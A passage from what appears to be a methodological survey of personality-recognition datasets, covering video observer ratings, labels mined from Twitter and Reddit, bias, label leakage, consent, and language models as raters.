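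The Japanese collection is much larger. *Joint Modeling of Big Five and HEXACO for Multimodal Apparent Personality-trait Recognition* (Masumura, Orihashi and colleagues, 2025) describes how 1,010 people each recorded ten short videos over Zoom, on subjects such as their hobbies, their favourite season and something they are bad at. Observers who knew none of them watched each video two or three times and answered 110 questions about the speaker. They gave about 5.9 million answers, or 29,000 per observer, so fatigue may well have affected some of the answers. Each person's videos are all in either the training data or the test data, so a model cannot score well by recognising people.

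This is the first collection of videos with observer ratings on HEXACO. Some of the questions are hard to answer from a minute of someone talking about tourist spots, such as whether the speaker would be tempted to use counterfeit money if sure of getting away with it. The observers still distinguished honesty-humility from the Big Five traits, since its strongest correlation with any of them was 0.43, with conscientiousness. Masumura and colleagues trained a model to predict both sets of traits together. Its scores were about as close to the labels as those of a second group of observers, but it distinguished honesty-humility from conscientiousness less well than people did, with a correlation of 0.65 between them in its predictions.

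### Why raters agree most about extraversion

In both video collections, raters agreed more about extraversion than about any other trait.

| Trait | YouTube vlogs, average of five raters | YouTube vlogs, one rater | Japanese videos, average of five raters (HEXACO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| Agreeableness | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Openness | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
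| Emotional stability (HEXACO: emotionality) | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

The first column gives the intraclass correlations that Idiap reports, and the second is calculated from them with the Spearman-Brown formula. The last column gives the correlation between the average ratings of two separate groups of five observers, which estimates the same kind of reliability as the first column. On the Big Five questionnaire, the Japanese figures were 0.77 for extraversion and 0.53 for neuroticism.

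Raters agree more on extraversion partly because it shows in almost any recording. Listeners can hear at once whether someone speaks loudly, quickly and cheerfully. Recordings rarely show whether someone meets deadlines, which is a sign of conscientiousness, or the private feelings that make up much of neuroticism. When raters lack evidence, they guess, and their guesses differ. The Japanese model's results fit this explanation. Using only the sound, it reached a correlation of 0.71 with the labels for extraversion and 0.53 with those for neuroticism.

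Another reason is that people seem to differ more in how extraverted they appear, which raises reliability. The published errors roughly support this. Models that saw only the Japanese speakers' faces predicted extraversion and neuroticism about equally badly, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.23, but their average error was about twice as large for extraversion, so the extraversion labels must be spread about twice as widely as the neuroticism labels.

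The number of raters researchers should pay for depends on the trait. With raters like those in the YouTube study, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take 7 raters per clip for extraversion and 28 for emotional stability.

### Turning choices into scores

When different people rate different clips, the labels depend partly on how generous each rater is. If raters compare clips instead, they don't have to decide what a score of 4 means. *Person Perception Biases Exposed* (Jacques Junior, Palmero and colleagues, 2020) adds that comparisons reduce order effects, such as rating someone low because the previous person was unusually lively.

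Models usually need a number for each clip, however, so researchers have to convert the choices. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. It gives clips A and B scores *a* and *b*, and assumes that a rater chooses A with probability

P(A over B) = *e*ᵃ / (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ)

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal and 67%, or odds of two to one, if A's score is 0.69 higher.

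Suppose raters compare clips A and B 30 times for extraversion and choose A 20 times. They also compare B and C 30 times and choose B 20 times. The odds are two to one in both cases, so the model puts A's score 0.69 above B's and B's 0.69 above C's. If C is set at 0, B scores 0.69 and A scores 1.39. Nobody has compared A with C, but the model predicts that raters would choose A 80% of the time. Researchers can therefore score thousands of clips without showing raters every possible pair.

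Real choices rarely fit a set of scores exactly. If raters now compare A with C 30 times and split 15 to 15, no set of scores matches all three results. Researchers therefore use maximum likelihood, which finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable. With those scores, each clip's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Here, the scores are 0 for C, 0.22 for B and 0.45 for A, and the predicted chance of A beating C falls to 61%.

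Researchers often rescale the results to run from 0 to 1. In this example, rescaling gives labels of 0, 0.5 and 1 both before and after the extra comparisons, although the raters' preference for A had become much weaker. The labels are also relative to the collection, so a score of 0.5 means that someone falls halfway between its extremes, not that they are moderately extraverted.

### First Impressions and its five adjective pairs

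ChaLearn's First Impressions is the best-known dataset built this way. Workers on Mechanical Turk watched two clips side by side and answered six questions by clicking "left", "right" or "don't know". They judged about 345,000 pairs, so the average clip appeared in about 69 comparisons. *Explaining First Impressions*, the organisers' paper, gives the number of pairs as 321,684, which matches Jacques Junior and colleagues' later count of the pairs that had a left-or-right answer for extraversion.

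The organisers fitted the Bradley-Terry-Luce model to each trait separately. They report that the resulting scores reproduced more than 65% of raters' choices in a test, compared with 50% for guessing. If the true figure is close to 65%, about a third of the individual choices contradict the final labels.

To measure agreement, the organisers had 12 other people judge the same 100 pairs and calculated the entropy of their answers, which is 0 when everyone makes the same choice and rises towards 1 as opinions divide. Conscientiousness had the lowest entropy, at 0.72, and openness the highest, at 0.85. Ignoring "don't know" answers, these values would result if every pair had split the judges about 80 to 20 for conscientiousness and 72 to 28 for openness. The online workers also found openness hardest, answering "don't know" for about 11% of pairs, compared with 7% for extraversion.

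It is surprising that extraversion didn't come first here, and the wording of the questions may be the reason. The workers never saw the names of the traits, only these adjectives:

| Trait in the dataset | Question put to the workers |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | Friendly (vs. reserved) |
| Agreeableness | Authentic (vs. self-interested) |
| Conscientiousness | Organized (vs. sloppy) |
| Emotional stability | Comfortable (vs. uneasy) |
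| Openness | Imaginative (vs. practical) |

Each pair of adjectives covers a small part of its trait, and some cover part of another. "Friendly" leaves out the assertiveness and energy of extraversion, and many people would use it for someone agreeable. "Authentic" and "self-interested" are closer to honesty-humility in HEXACO than to the compassion and trust of Big Five agreeableness. "Comfortable" may describe how someone feels in front of a camera rather than how calm they usually are. "Practical" isn't the opposite of "imaginative", so raters have to choose between two qualities that one person can have. Raters can see sloppiness in a messy room or uncombed hair, which could explain the high agreement on conscientiousness.

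The organisers acknowledge that a validated questionnaire would have many more questions, and say that their short version let them label thousands of clips, whereas psychologists might manage several dozen. The trade is reasonable, but it limits what the labels mean. *AVI-Personality* (2026), which introduces a rival dataset of video interviews, criticises the labels more strongly, describing them as general impressions rather than theoretically grounded traits.

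Answers to the sixth question suggest that workers' general impressions strongly influenced the trait labels. The question asked which of two people the worker would rather invite to a job interview, and the five trait labels together account for 91% of the variance in the answers. A strong link is natural because employers care about personality. But the same worker answered all six questions about a pair at once, so someone who liked the person on the left could click "left" six times. Such shared errors raise the correlations between the labels.

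### The same video in training and test data

ChaLearn's organisers made the 10,000 clips by cutting 3,060 YouTube videos into up to six clips each. They put 6,000 clips in the training set and 2,000 each in the validation and test sets, without keeping clips from the same video together. As a result, 83.7% of the validation clips and 84% of the test clips come from the same video as at least one training clip. Novikov and colleagues also noted this overlap, and found that later studies use the official split.

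The organisers reply that the clips show different moments, so the pose, camera angle and behaviour can vary a lot. But clips from the same video usually share the same person and voice, and their labels tend to be similar. The standard deviation of the labels averages about 0.07 within a video and must be about 0.15 across the whole collection, judging by the error from always guessing the same value.

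A program could score well without detecting personality at all, by recognising a video it had seen in training and copying that clip's label. A rough calculation, assuming normally distributed labels, gives such a program about 0.90 to 0.92 on the contest's measure (one minus the average error) for clips with a counterpart in the training data. That is close to the 2017 winner's 0.917 and well above the 0.881 of a constant guess. The calculation doesn't show that the winner recognised people, but the official test can't rule it out.

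Novikov and colleagues point out that the labels in First Impressions apply to clips rather than people, and that SSPNet has the same design. On that view, two clips of one person are separate examples, and the same person can appear in both the training and test sets if the model will only be used to assess people it has already seen. A model for assessing strangers needs a stricter test, which researchers can get by keeping all clips from the same YouTube account in the same set. This is slightly better than grouping clips by video, because 181 accounts supplied more than one video. The YouTube vlog corpus avoids the problem because it has only one clip per person.

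Labels differ by about 0.07 between clips of the same video and by 0.05 between videos from the same account. The second figure compares the average labels of whole videos, and averaging removes some of the noise, so the lower figure is not evidence that people make a steadier impression across videos than within one.

### RecruitView

Clinical psychologists, rather than online workers, labelled RecruitView (Gupta, Sheth and colleagues, 2025). Students at Manipal universities in India recorded answers to interview questions in classrooms, at home or elsewhere. The psychologists compared pairs of answers to the same question. For each Big Five trait, overall personality and six aspects of interview performance, such as confidence, they chose the higher-rated answer or declared a tie.

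The experts made about 27,310 judgements comparing 2,011 clips on 12 qualities. The average clip took part in about 27 comparisons per quality if each judgement covered all 12 qualities, or about two if each covered only one. Both figures are well below the 69 in First Impressions, though expert judgements may be less noisy.

Gupta and colleagues tried several ways of converting choices into scores, including the Elo system from chess, and settled on a multinomial logit model. For two clips, its formula is the same as Bradley-Terry-Luce, but the model adds a penalty that favours solutions in which the 12 scores follow a few common patterns. If a clip has few comparisons for openness, its results on other qualities help to estimate its openness score. This makes good use of sparse data, but it can also make the qualities look more alike than the psychologists found them. Overall performance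 correlates at 0.80 with agreeableness and 0.74 with conscientiousness. Both the penalty and the psychologists' general liking for a candidate may contribute to these correlations.

Comparing only answers to the same question is fair to the candidates, since nobody has to weigh a story about teamwork against a list of hobbies. But no chain of comparisons links a clip from one of the 76 questions to a clip from another, so the choices can't show which of the two people seemed more extraverted. Gupta and colleagues deal with this by centring the scores within each question, which in effect treats the average answer to every question as equally extraverted. Students received their sets of questions at random, so the groups should be similar on average, but with about 26 clips per question they will often differ by chance.

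### Gender, ethnicity, age and looks

Asking raters to compare two people removes differences in how they use a scale, but not a stereotype that most of them share. If raters tend to think women are more outgoing, they will choose the woman more often when comparing her with a man, and women's scores for this trait will rise.

Jacques Junior and colleagues were the first to analyse the original choices behind First Impressions, not just the final scores. The table below covers pairs of one man and one woman. The remaining pairs in the last two columns are ties.

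| Label | Raters chose the woman | Woman has higher final score | Man has higher final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 55.3% | 61.6% | 36.7% |
| Openness | 53.6% | 59.6% | 38.4% |
| Conscientiousness | 52.1% | 54.5% | 43.8% |
| Interview | 51.8% | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Emotional stability | 51.4% | 52.7% | 45.4% |
| Agreeableness | 49.7% | 48.4% | 49.3% |

The paper concludes that converting choices to scores may magnify bias. Its figures are right, but a sound conversion can also produce an increase like this. If every woman had a 55% chance of being chosen over every man, raters would choose the woman in 55% of pairs, but a perfectly accurate scoring method would put every woman slightly above every man, so the woman would have the higher score in 100% of pairs. Scores based on dozens of choices are less noisy than single choices, which makes a small, consistent preference easier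 to see. The warning still holds in practice, because anyone who ranks people by these scores, or splits them into "high" and "low", will get a larger gender gap than the one in the raters' choices.

Raters also preferred white people to African-American people on every trait, choosing them in 52% to 54% of pairs. White people had the higher final score in 56% to 59% of the same pairs. The differences between Asian and white people were small and inconsistent. Online workers also labelled ethnicity, so these labels record how people looked to others. The people shown were labelled white in 86% of clips, African-American in 11% and Asian in 3%.

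The labels for interview invitations differ more by ethnicity than by gender, although *Explaining First Impressions* reports that gender bias is stronger. The paper bases this on the labels' stronger correlations with gender, which is misleading because a correlation shrinks when one of the groups is small. Being female correlates with the invitation label at 0.07 and being African-American at −0.07, but after adjusting for group size, the gap is about 0.14 standard deviations between women and men and 0.22 between African-American people and everyone else. The organisers' own invitation rates also show a larger ethnic gap: 56% for women and 50% for men, compared with 54% for white people and 44% for African-American people. For extraversion, the gender gap is still larger after the adjustment.

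Jacques Junior and colleagues trained one neural network to estimate how attractive a face is and another to estimate how old it looks, then applied both to pairs of white people of the same gender. Raters tended to choose the more attractive person, and did so more often as the difference in attractiveness grew. The effect was stronger for some traits than for others, and strongest when both people were women. Raters favoured the older of two men on every trait except openness and extraversion, but mostly favoured the younger of two women on all traits.

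The attractiveness result is less certain than it looks. The network was trained on photographs of neutral faces, most of them Asian, rated by volunteers aged 18 to 27, but here it was applied to white people who were speaking. *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* also cites evidence that expression is the main reason the same face seems more attractive or trustworthy in one picture than in another. A smile could therefore raise both the network's estimate of attractiveness and the rater's impression of friendliness, without one causing the other. An earlier survey by Jacques Junior and colleagues cites a study in which attractiveness varied more between photographs of the same person than between people.

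It is also hard to say how much of these differences is due to prejudice. First Impressions has no self-reports, so nobody can check whether the women in the clips were in fact more outgoing than the men. Real differences could plausibly explain the extraversion ratings, but they are a much weaker explanation for why raters would think older men are better organised than younger men, and younger women better organised than older women.

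### Tools that still use First Impressions

Researchers still build on First Impressions ten years after its release. *Perception or Prejudice?*, the 2026 benchmark for multimodal language models, takes its clips and scores from the dataset. In *OpenAHBU*, Wu, Huo and colleagues (2026) describe a free face-analysis toolkit with four models for apparent personality. They follow the ChaLearn benchmark and use the official split wherever a dataset has one, so the overlapping videos in the ChaLearn split affect their test as well.

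Wu and colleagues say that the toolkit estimates "individual-level" traits from a 15-second video, and class personality as a long-term psychological state. The labels don't support that description, because they record what strangers thought of one clip. Liao and colleagues, whose benchmark also includes First Impressions, warned in 2022 that behaviour in such short clips may not represent lasting traits. The original "neuroticism" labels run from uneasy to comfortable, so users should also check which of these a high score means in any tool trained on this dataset.

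## Datasets with labels mined from social media

Researchers mine labels by searching for people who have published their personality type or test scores, then downloading those people's other posts. A small team can label thousands of people in days this way, but those people never agreed to take part in a study.

### Searching Twitter for four letters

Plank and Hovy (2015), in *Personality Traits on Twitter*, gave themselves one week to gather as much personality data as they could. They searched for tweets that contained one of the 16 MBTI types and the word "Briggs", which people misspell less often than "Myers". They checked the results by hand and removed tweets that named more than one type, about 30% of the total. These usually came from bots or from people describing a change of type or somebody else's type. After removing users whose gender they couldn't tell, they had 1,500 left.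 They downloaded between 100 and 2,000 of each user's most recent tweets, 1.2 million in total.

The dataset omits people who give their type without mentioning Briggs, because the search pattern doesn't match their tweets. The rule about multiple types doesn't catch a tweet that names only a friend's type.

In *Creating TwiSty*, Verhoeven, Daelemans and Plank (2016) extended the method to German, Italian, Dutch, French, Portuguese and Spanish. They searched for each type together with common words in the language, such as the Spanish "soy" ("I am"), instead of "Briggs". They marked whether each tweet stated its author's type, and discarded authors whose type remained in doubt. The searches found 46,304 candidate tweets, which yielded 18,168 people. There are fewer people than tweets partly because one person can tweet their type several times.

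Many of the false hits were typing errors. "Infp" is a common misspelling of "info", and "estp" of the Spanish "esto" ("this"). Only 15% of the Spanish candidates for ESTP passed the manual checks, compared with 53% for the other 15 types. Without these checks, most of the Spanish users labelled ESTP would probably have been included because of a typo.

Many users also tweet in more than one language. Verhoeven and colleagues ran three language identification programs on every tweet and took a majority vote, which confirmed the expected language for 71% to 75% of tweets.

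### Forum posts and Reddit flairs

The Kaggle set, named after the data science website that hosts it, comes from PersonalityCafe, a forum for discussing personality. It contains the last 50 posts by each of 8,675 people, collected in 2017. That is about 1,226 words per person, less than twice the length of a student essay in the Essays dataset. The file has only two columns, personality type and posts, so it doesn't show how each person got their label.

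Reddit offers more text and a wider range of subjects. On many of its forums, called subreddits, users can display a short description, called a flair, next to their name. On forums about the MBTI, the flair usually gives the person's type. Gjurković and Šnajder (2018) used these flairs to build MBTI9k, which covers 9,111 people who had each written more than 1,000 words of comments.

They began by listing every user whose flair seemed to mention a type. Some flairs were false hits, such as "KentJude", which contains the letters ENTJ. Others needed interpretation, such as "to Infjnity and Beyond", which refers to INFJ. They discarded flairs they couldn't resolve, such as XNFJ, and users whose flairs gave different types. This makes the labels cleaner but removes people who get different results on different tests, so the remaining labels look more stable than people's test results are.

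At that point they had only 16 ESFJs and 23 ESTJs. To find more people with rare types, they searched comments for statements such as "I am an ESFJ" and checked the results by hand. A model could therefore learn to recognise people who announce their type in conversation rather than people with a rare type.

The table shows how many people in each dataset have the letters I and N, alongside the US population estimates that Gjurković and Šnajder cite.

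| Dataset | People | Text per person | Introverted | Intuitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plank and Hovy | 1,500 | 100 to 2,000 tweets | 64% | 77% |
| TwiSty | 18,168 | About 1,900 to 2,600 tweets (median, by language) | 55% | 70% |
| Kaggle | 8,675 | 50 posts | 77% | 86% |
| MBTI9k | 9,111 | More than 1,000 words of comments | 78% | 87% |
| PANDORA (users with a type) | About 9,000 | About 1,700 comments on average, all users | 79% | 89% |
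| US population | – | – | 51% | 27% |

### How PANDORA got its Big Five scores

PANDORA extends MBTI9k with more users and other labels. It has 17.6 million comments by 10,288 users, of whom 9,084 have an MBTI type, mostly from flairs, and 1,608 have Big Five scores. Some users also have labels for age, gender, location or the Enneagram, a popular system of nine personality types.

Big Five scores were much harder to collect than types. People rarely put five numbers in a flair and instead report them in comments, typically under a post that links to an online test, and every test has its own format. Gjurković and colleagues extracted the scores in several steps, each of which can add errors.

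The search selected comments that contained "agreeableness", "openness" and "extraversion", the trait names people were most likely to spell correctly. It missed people who abbreviated the names or described their results loosely, so it favoured those who pasted in a full report.

**Identifying the test.** They followed the link in the original post to find out which test the commenter had taken. They discarded results from services that estimate personality from a person's writing, since those scores are another program's predictions.

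**Extracting the scores.** PANDORA used search patterns written for each test and checked every result by hand. The patterns were right for about 80% of reports, and the scores for the other 20% were entered manually. This gave labels for about 1,000 people from 12 tests. The manual check is one of PANDORA's strengths because automatic extraction alone would have left those errors in the data.

Another 600 people, or 37% of those with Big Five labels, had replied to posts without a link to a test. Gjurković and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the test from the wording and layout of each person's report. It scored 0.81 out of 1 on held-out reports, so some of the 600 people's scores are almost certainly attributed to the wrong test.

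**Converting everything to percentiles.** A percentile is the percentage of a comparison group who score lower. Some tests report percentiles and others report raw scores, often on the same 0 to 100 scale. If raw scores are normally distributed with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the conversion is

percentile = 100 × Φ((raw score − *m*) / *s*)

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. Suppose someone reports a raw extraversion score of 60 on a test whose takers average 50, with a standard deviation of 15. That puts them at the 75th percentile. If the classifier mistakes the test for one that reports percentiles, their label stays at 60.

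Gjurković and colleagues converted scores from two tests, Truity and HEXACO, for which they had the necessary figures. They kept percentiles from other tests as reported, although the comparison groups differ. One website may compare a person with everyone who took its test, and another with students of the same age and gender, so a label of 70 can mean different things for two users.

Some people reported words instead of numbers, such as "typical" or "rock-bottom", and the team mapped these to values from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. Agreeableness averages 50 among results reported in words and 42 among percentiles, while openness averages 67 in both. The gap for agreeableness may be a real difference between the two groups of people, but it would also appear if test websites described low agreeableness in gentle terms.

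The best simple models still predicted the scores from users' comments with correlations of 0.39 for extraversion and 0.27 or 0.28 for the other traits. Gjurković and colleagues also improved some predictions by using the thousands of MBTI labels, which are coarser but more plentiful. They trained classifiers on people who had only a type, and gave the classifiers' predictions to the Big Five model as extra input. Compared with a model that used only words and short letter sequences, this raised the correlation from 0.16 to 0.27 for conscientiousness and from 0.33 to 0.39 for extraversion, but it did not help for openness.

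### A sample full of introverts

Four types, INTP, INTJ, INFP and INFJ, make up 75% of PANDORA users with a type label but only about 11% of the US population in the estimates above. Several kinds of selection probably contribute. Plank and Hovy cite evidence that introverts prefer to communicate online. They also noticed that people like to tweet about how rare their type is, for example that only 1% to 2% of people are INFJs. INFJ was the most common type in their dataset, at 17%. Reddit users usually get their label by taking part in a forum about personality types, which may appeal especially to people who enjoy abstract ideas.

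The proportion of introverts in TwiSty varies widely by language, so the preference for online communication can't be the whole explanation. Introverts make up 78% of the Italian users but only 38% of the Dutch ones. The national populations are unlikely to differ that much. The search words, or a test popular in one country, could have brought in different kinds of people.

PANDORA's users with Big Five scores seem much less skewed than those with personality type labels. On average, they are at the 37th percentile for extraversion and the 62nd for openness.

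The skew makes accuracy misleading. In PANDORA, a program that calls everyone an introvert is right 79% of the time, and one that calls everyone intuitive is right 89% of the time. Of Plank and Hovy's four classifiers, the one for sensing and intuition had the highest accuracy, 77.4%, but always answering "intuitive" would have scored 77.5%. The classifier for introversion and extraversion improved most over always giving the most common answer, scoring 72.5% compared with 64.1% for always answering "introvert".

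Researchers often use macro-F1 to deal with this. For extraverts, precision is the share of people the model calls extraverts who have that label, and recall is the share of labelled extraverts that the model finds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two classes, so both classes count equally even if there are far fewer extraverts than introverts. A program that never predicts "extravert" has an F1 of 0 for that class, so its macro-F1 can't exceed 0.50.

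Suppose a model correctly identifies 90% of PANDORA's introverts and 50% of its extraverts. Always predicting "introvert" would give an accuracy of 79% and a macro-F1 of 0.44. The model's accuracy is barely higher, at 82%, but its macro-F1 is much higher, at 0.71. On a sample with equal numbers of introverts and extraverts, the same model's accuracy would be only 70%.

| Letters | Larger class in PANDORA | Accuracy of always choosing it | Macro-F1 of always choosing it | Macro-F1 of the best model |
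|---|---|---|---|---|
| I/E | Introverted | 79% | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| N/S | Intuitive | 89% | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| T/F | Thinking | 64% | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| P/J | Perceiving | 59% | 0.37 | 0.64 |

The pair with the highest constant accuracy, intuition and sensing, is the one on which the trained model does worst.

Gjurković and Šnajder's model predicted the full four-letter type with at most one letter wrong for 82% of people in MBTI9k, which they describe as comparable to the reliability of standard tests. But always guessing INTP would do the same for 68%. The model's advantage is larger for exact matches, at about 41% compared with 25% for always guessing INTP.

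### When the text gives the label away

People who publish their personality type tend to talk about it, which can cause label leakage. If someone's posts include "as an INFP, I hate small talk", a program can find the label without learning anything about how INFPs write.

Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Understand You Better?*, audited samples from three collections and found leakage in 31.2% of the Kaggle sample, 16.6% of the PANDORA sample and 0.6% of the Twitter sample. They do not define the unit, but it is probably posts or sentences rather than people. They sampled equal numbers of people of each type where possible, so the rates may not hold for the full datasets. The ranking makes sense because PersonalityCafe users are there to discuss personality, whereas most tweets are about something else, and Plank and Hovy removed tweets that named a type before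 training their models. However, 43% of the Twitter sample was noise, such as links, garbled characters and texts too short to be informative.

Leakage can raise scores considerably on the Kaggle set. *Predicting judging-perceiving of Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) in online social forum* reports results for the fourth letter with and without the names of the 16 types in the posts. Removing the names lowered the best macro-F1 from 0.81 to 0.64 and the same model's accuracy from 82% to 66%. Always answering "perceiving" would give about 60% accuracy. Of the five earlier papers on the same data that the study lists, only one mentioned removing the type names, so high scores from that period may mostly reflect detection of those names.

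Labels can still leak after the type names are masked. Li and colleagues describe people using MBTI jargon, such as "Te" for extraverted thinking, or a partial type such as "xSxP", and people posting results from a different questionnaire, such as their Big Five scores. Posted scores are a particular risk in PANDORA, where people's Big Five labels come from their own comments. Gjurković and colleagues downloaded all comments by these users from 2015 onwards, and do not mention removing the ones that contained the scores.

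Gjurković and Šnajder masked MBTI9k more thoroughly. They deleted all comments from 122 subreddits about the MBTI, 7.1% of the total, and replaced type names and related jargon elsewhere with placeholders. The most informative features for introversion and extraversion still included the phrase "i'm an extrovert" and the number of comments a person had written on MBTI forums, which the researchers had kept as a separate feature.

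The best macro-F1 for introversion and extraversion was 0.83 on MBTI9k, but Gjurković and colleagues reached only 0.65 on PANDORA with largely the same users. The PANDORA paper doesn't explain the drop. Leftover leakage in MBTI9k is one possible cause, but the models and features also differed.

Topics are harder to remove than words, because they may be a genuine sign of personality. Someone who often writes about philosophy may well be high in openness. But a model that relies on forum topics may fail on people who write about other subjects. In the Kaggle experiment, removing all nouns from the masked posts lowered the leading classifier's macro-F1 from 0.64 to 0.59, so subject matter probably accounted for part of the performance that remained after masking.

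Models can also use gender as a shortcut for predicting the thinking and feeling labels. Plank and Hovy found that gender helped to predict these labels even when their sample had equal numbers of men and women. Gjurković and colleagues used a program that guesses gender from text. Of the women it identified correctly, 47% were thinking types, compared with 64% of the women it mistook for men. Thinking and feeling were the easiest letters to predict in PANDORA, but some of that accuracy could have come from recognising a masculine or feminine writing style.

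Papers published in 2026 still use the Kaggle set and PANDORA as benchmarks. A reader comparing their results should first check whether the papers removed the same words from the posts, since that choice can affect the results more than the choice of model.

### How MBTIBench turns readers' votes into soft labels

Li and colleagues used their audit to build MBTIBench, a set of 286 people from the Kaggle, PANDORA and Twitter collections. They took six people of each type from each collection, except for one PANDORA type that had only four. After removing leaks and noise by hand, they gave the posts to three annotators with English degrees, whom they had trained with help from psychologists.

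For each pair of letters, the annotators chose one of four answers. For the first pair, these were E+ (clearly extraverted), E−, I− and I+ (clearly introverted). Agreement was moderate, with Fleiss' kappa ranging from 0.46 for judging versus perceiving to 0.55 for thinking versus feeling.

The team then combined the three answers into a soft label, a value from 0 to 1 in place of a letter. A simple average would treat all annotators as equally good. Li and colleagues instead used expectation-maximisation (EM), which estimates the right answers and each annotator's habits together:

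1. They take the median of the three answers as a provisional truth for each person.
2. They count how often each annotator gives each answer to provisional extraverts and to provisional introverts.
3. They use these rates to calculate how probable it is that each person is an extravert.
4. They recalculate the annotators' rates from the new probabilities, and repeat until the probabilities hardly change.

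If *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are the three answers, the probability in the third step is

P(E | *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃) = P(E) P(*r*₁|E) P(*r*₂|E) P(*r*₃|E) / [P(E) P(*r*₁|E) P(*r*₂|E) P(*r*₃|E) + P(I) P(*r*₁|I) P(*r*₂|I) P(*r*₃|I)]

Suppose half of the people are extraverts, and three annotators answer E−, E− and I− for one person. Each annotator gives the weak answer on the correct side 40% of the time and the weak answer on the wrong side 20% of the time. The probability of these three answers is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.032 for an extravert and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.016 for an introvert, so the probability that the person is an extravert is 0.67. If the third annotator instead answers I− equally often for extraverts and introverts, that answer carries no information, and the probability rises to 0.80.

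Finally, the team rescaled the results using the cumulative frequencies of the answer combinations on each side of 0.5. Three answers of E+ became an extraversion label of 1, and the answers I−, E−, I− became 0.33.

This is a sensible way to allow for annotators of different quality, but the formula assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently, and these three had learned the same rules from the same examples. The probability is also an estimate of how likely someone is to be an extravert, not of how extraverted they are. A short text by an extremely outgoing person could get a middling label because it contains few clues.

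Li and colleagues say the many middling labels confirm that most people don't have extreme personalities. That is probably true, but the labels are weak evidence for it, because uncertain annotators and the rescaling would also produce middling values.

The six language models the team tested in 2024, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, predicted the labels poorly. On judging and perceiving, none had a lower average error than a constant guess at the mean, with any of the four prompting methods. The models were given at most 80 tokens of each post, which made the test harder.

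### Were 29% of the types wrong?

Li and colleagues call about 29% of the self-reported labels incorrect because the annotators assigned different ones. They don't say whether this means 29% of people or of letters, and the figures fit both. For Kaggle, 29.17% is 28 of 96 people or 112 of 384 letters.

If 29% of people had at least one changed letter, the annotators would have recovered the complete type of 71% of strangers from posts without any type names. Gjurković and Šnajder's models achieved only about 41% with far more text, so it is more likely that the annotators disagreed with 29% of the individual letters.

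On either reading, the people may still have been right about themselves. They had answered a questionnaire about their lives, while the annotators judged a selection of their posts. The annotators also followed rules that linked style to personality. They took exclamation marks and "we" as signs of extraversion, frequent use of "I" as a sign of introversion, and casual grammar as a sign of perceiving. An introvert who writes enthusiastic replies to friends would count as an extravert under these rules. Li and colleagues suggest that many introverts were relabelled as extraverts because social media encourages outgoing behaviour. If so, the original labels may correctly describe the people, and the new ones their posts.

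Some of the self-reported types must be wrong, since people take unofficial tests and report old results. Even when people retake the official MBTI, an estimated 17% to 20% get a different letter on any one scale, so a disagreement rate of 29% is not far above that. To find out which labels were wrong, researchers would have to give the same users a good questionnaire.

MBTIBench is best understood as a dataset of observer ratings, not as a corrected set of self-reports.

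Sanja Stajner and Seren Yenikent had already annotated a widely used Twitter dataset and compared readers' judgements with self-reported types, in a 2021 paper on why MBTI types are difficult to detect from text. Li and colleagues based their guidelines and sampling on that work, but criticise it for ignoring noise in the data, not having annotators read each person's complete sample, and not testing its conclusions on models.

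*A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (Gjurković, 2025), a thesis that uses PANDORA, describes a system that matches things people have written to statements in personality questionnaires. To avoid guessing from sparse evidence, the system gives no score for a trait if it finds too few matches. A user might get an openness score but none for neuroticism, and can see which of their statements led to the score.

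### Consent and deletion

Researchers who mine labels usually don't ask for consent. Gjurković and colleagues had approval from an ethics board. They relied on a rule in the ethics code for psychological research that allows archival research without individual consent if confidentiality is protected and disclosure would not expose people to legal liability or damage their finances, employability or reputation. They also point out that Reddit's user agreement informs users that their comments are public and available to other services.

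The argument from the user agreement is weak because users who agree that strangers may read a comment about a personality test have not thereby agreed that researchers may combine it with years of other comments, an age and a location. Flairs can also contain sensitive information. Gjurković and Šnajder found users who gave medical diagnoses, their marital status or the personality types of their partners. Reddit users are mostly anonymous, which reduces the risk, but a long comment history can contain enough detail to identify someone.

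Gjurković and colleagues removed content from PANDORA when users asked them to, and promised to do the same for future requests. Participants in RU-ADEPT could withdraw during the study, but Reddit users can ask for removal only if they come across the research and learn that PANDORA includes them.

The way a dataset is shared also affects whether deleted posts remain available. The Kaggle file contains the posts themselves, so a copy stays complete even if someone deletes their account. *TwiSty* (2016) contains only user and tweet IDs, so other researchers have to download the text from Twitter and cannot get tweets that have since been deleted. This protects people better, but two teams working a few years apart will have different texts, which makes their results harder to compare.

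The TwiSty files still link each account number to a personality type and a gender after the user deletes their tweets. The team sometimes inferred the gender from a profile picture. *Self-Reported Myers-Briggs Personality Types on Twitter*, a larger collection, provides the account numbers and types of 68,958 people, some of whom had simply tweeted "I am an" followed by four letters.

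## Labels written or corrected with language models

Mined labels exist only for people who have published a personality type or test score. A language model can label anyone whose text or video is available, but the label is the model's estimate. Researchers use these models to rate real people, to draft annotations that people then check, and to write new text that fits a chosen personality.

### Models as raters of real people

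In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate 1,000 adults from myPersonality who had completed the 100-item IPIP questionnaire. They gave the models each person's last 200 status updates, 20 at a time, and asked for a score from 1 to 5 on each trait. They repeated every request three times and averaged the results. The scores correlated with self-reports at 0.27 on average for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4, and the models reached most of this accuracy long before they had read all 200 updates.

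For 68 of these people, Facebook friends had also filled in a ten-item questionnaire. The friends' ratings correlated with self-reports at 0.30 on average, so Peters and Matz conclude that the models are about as accurate as human observers. They may be right, but with 68 people, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.50.

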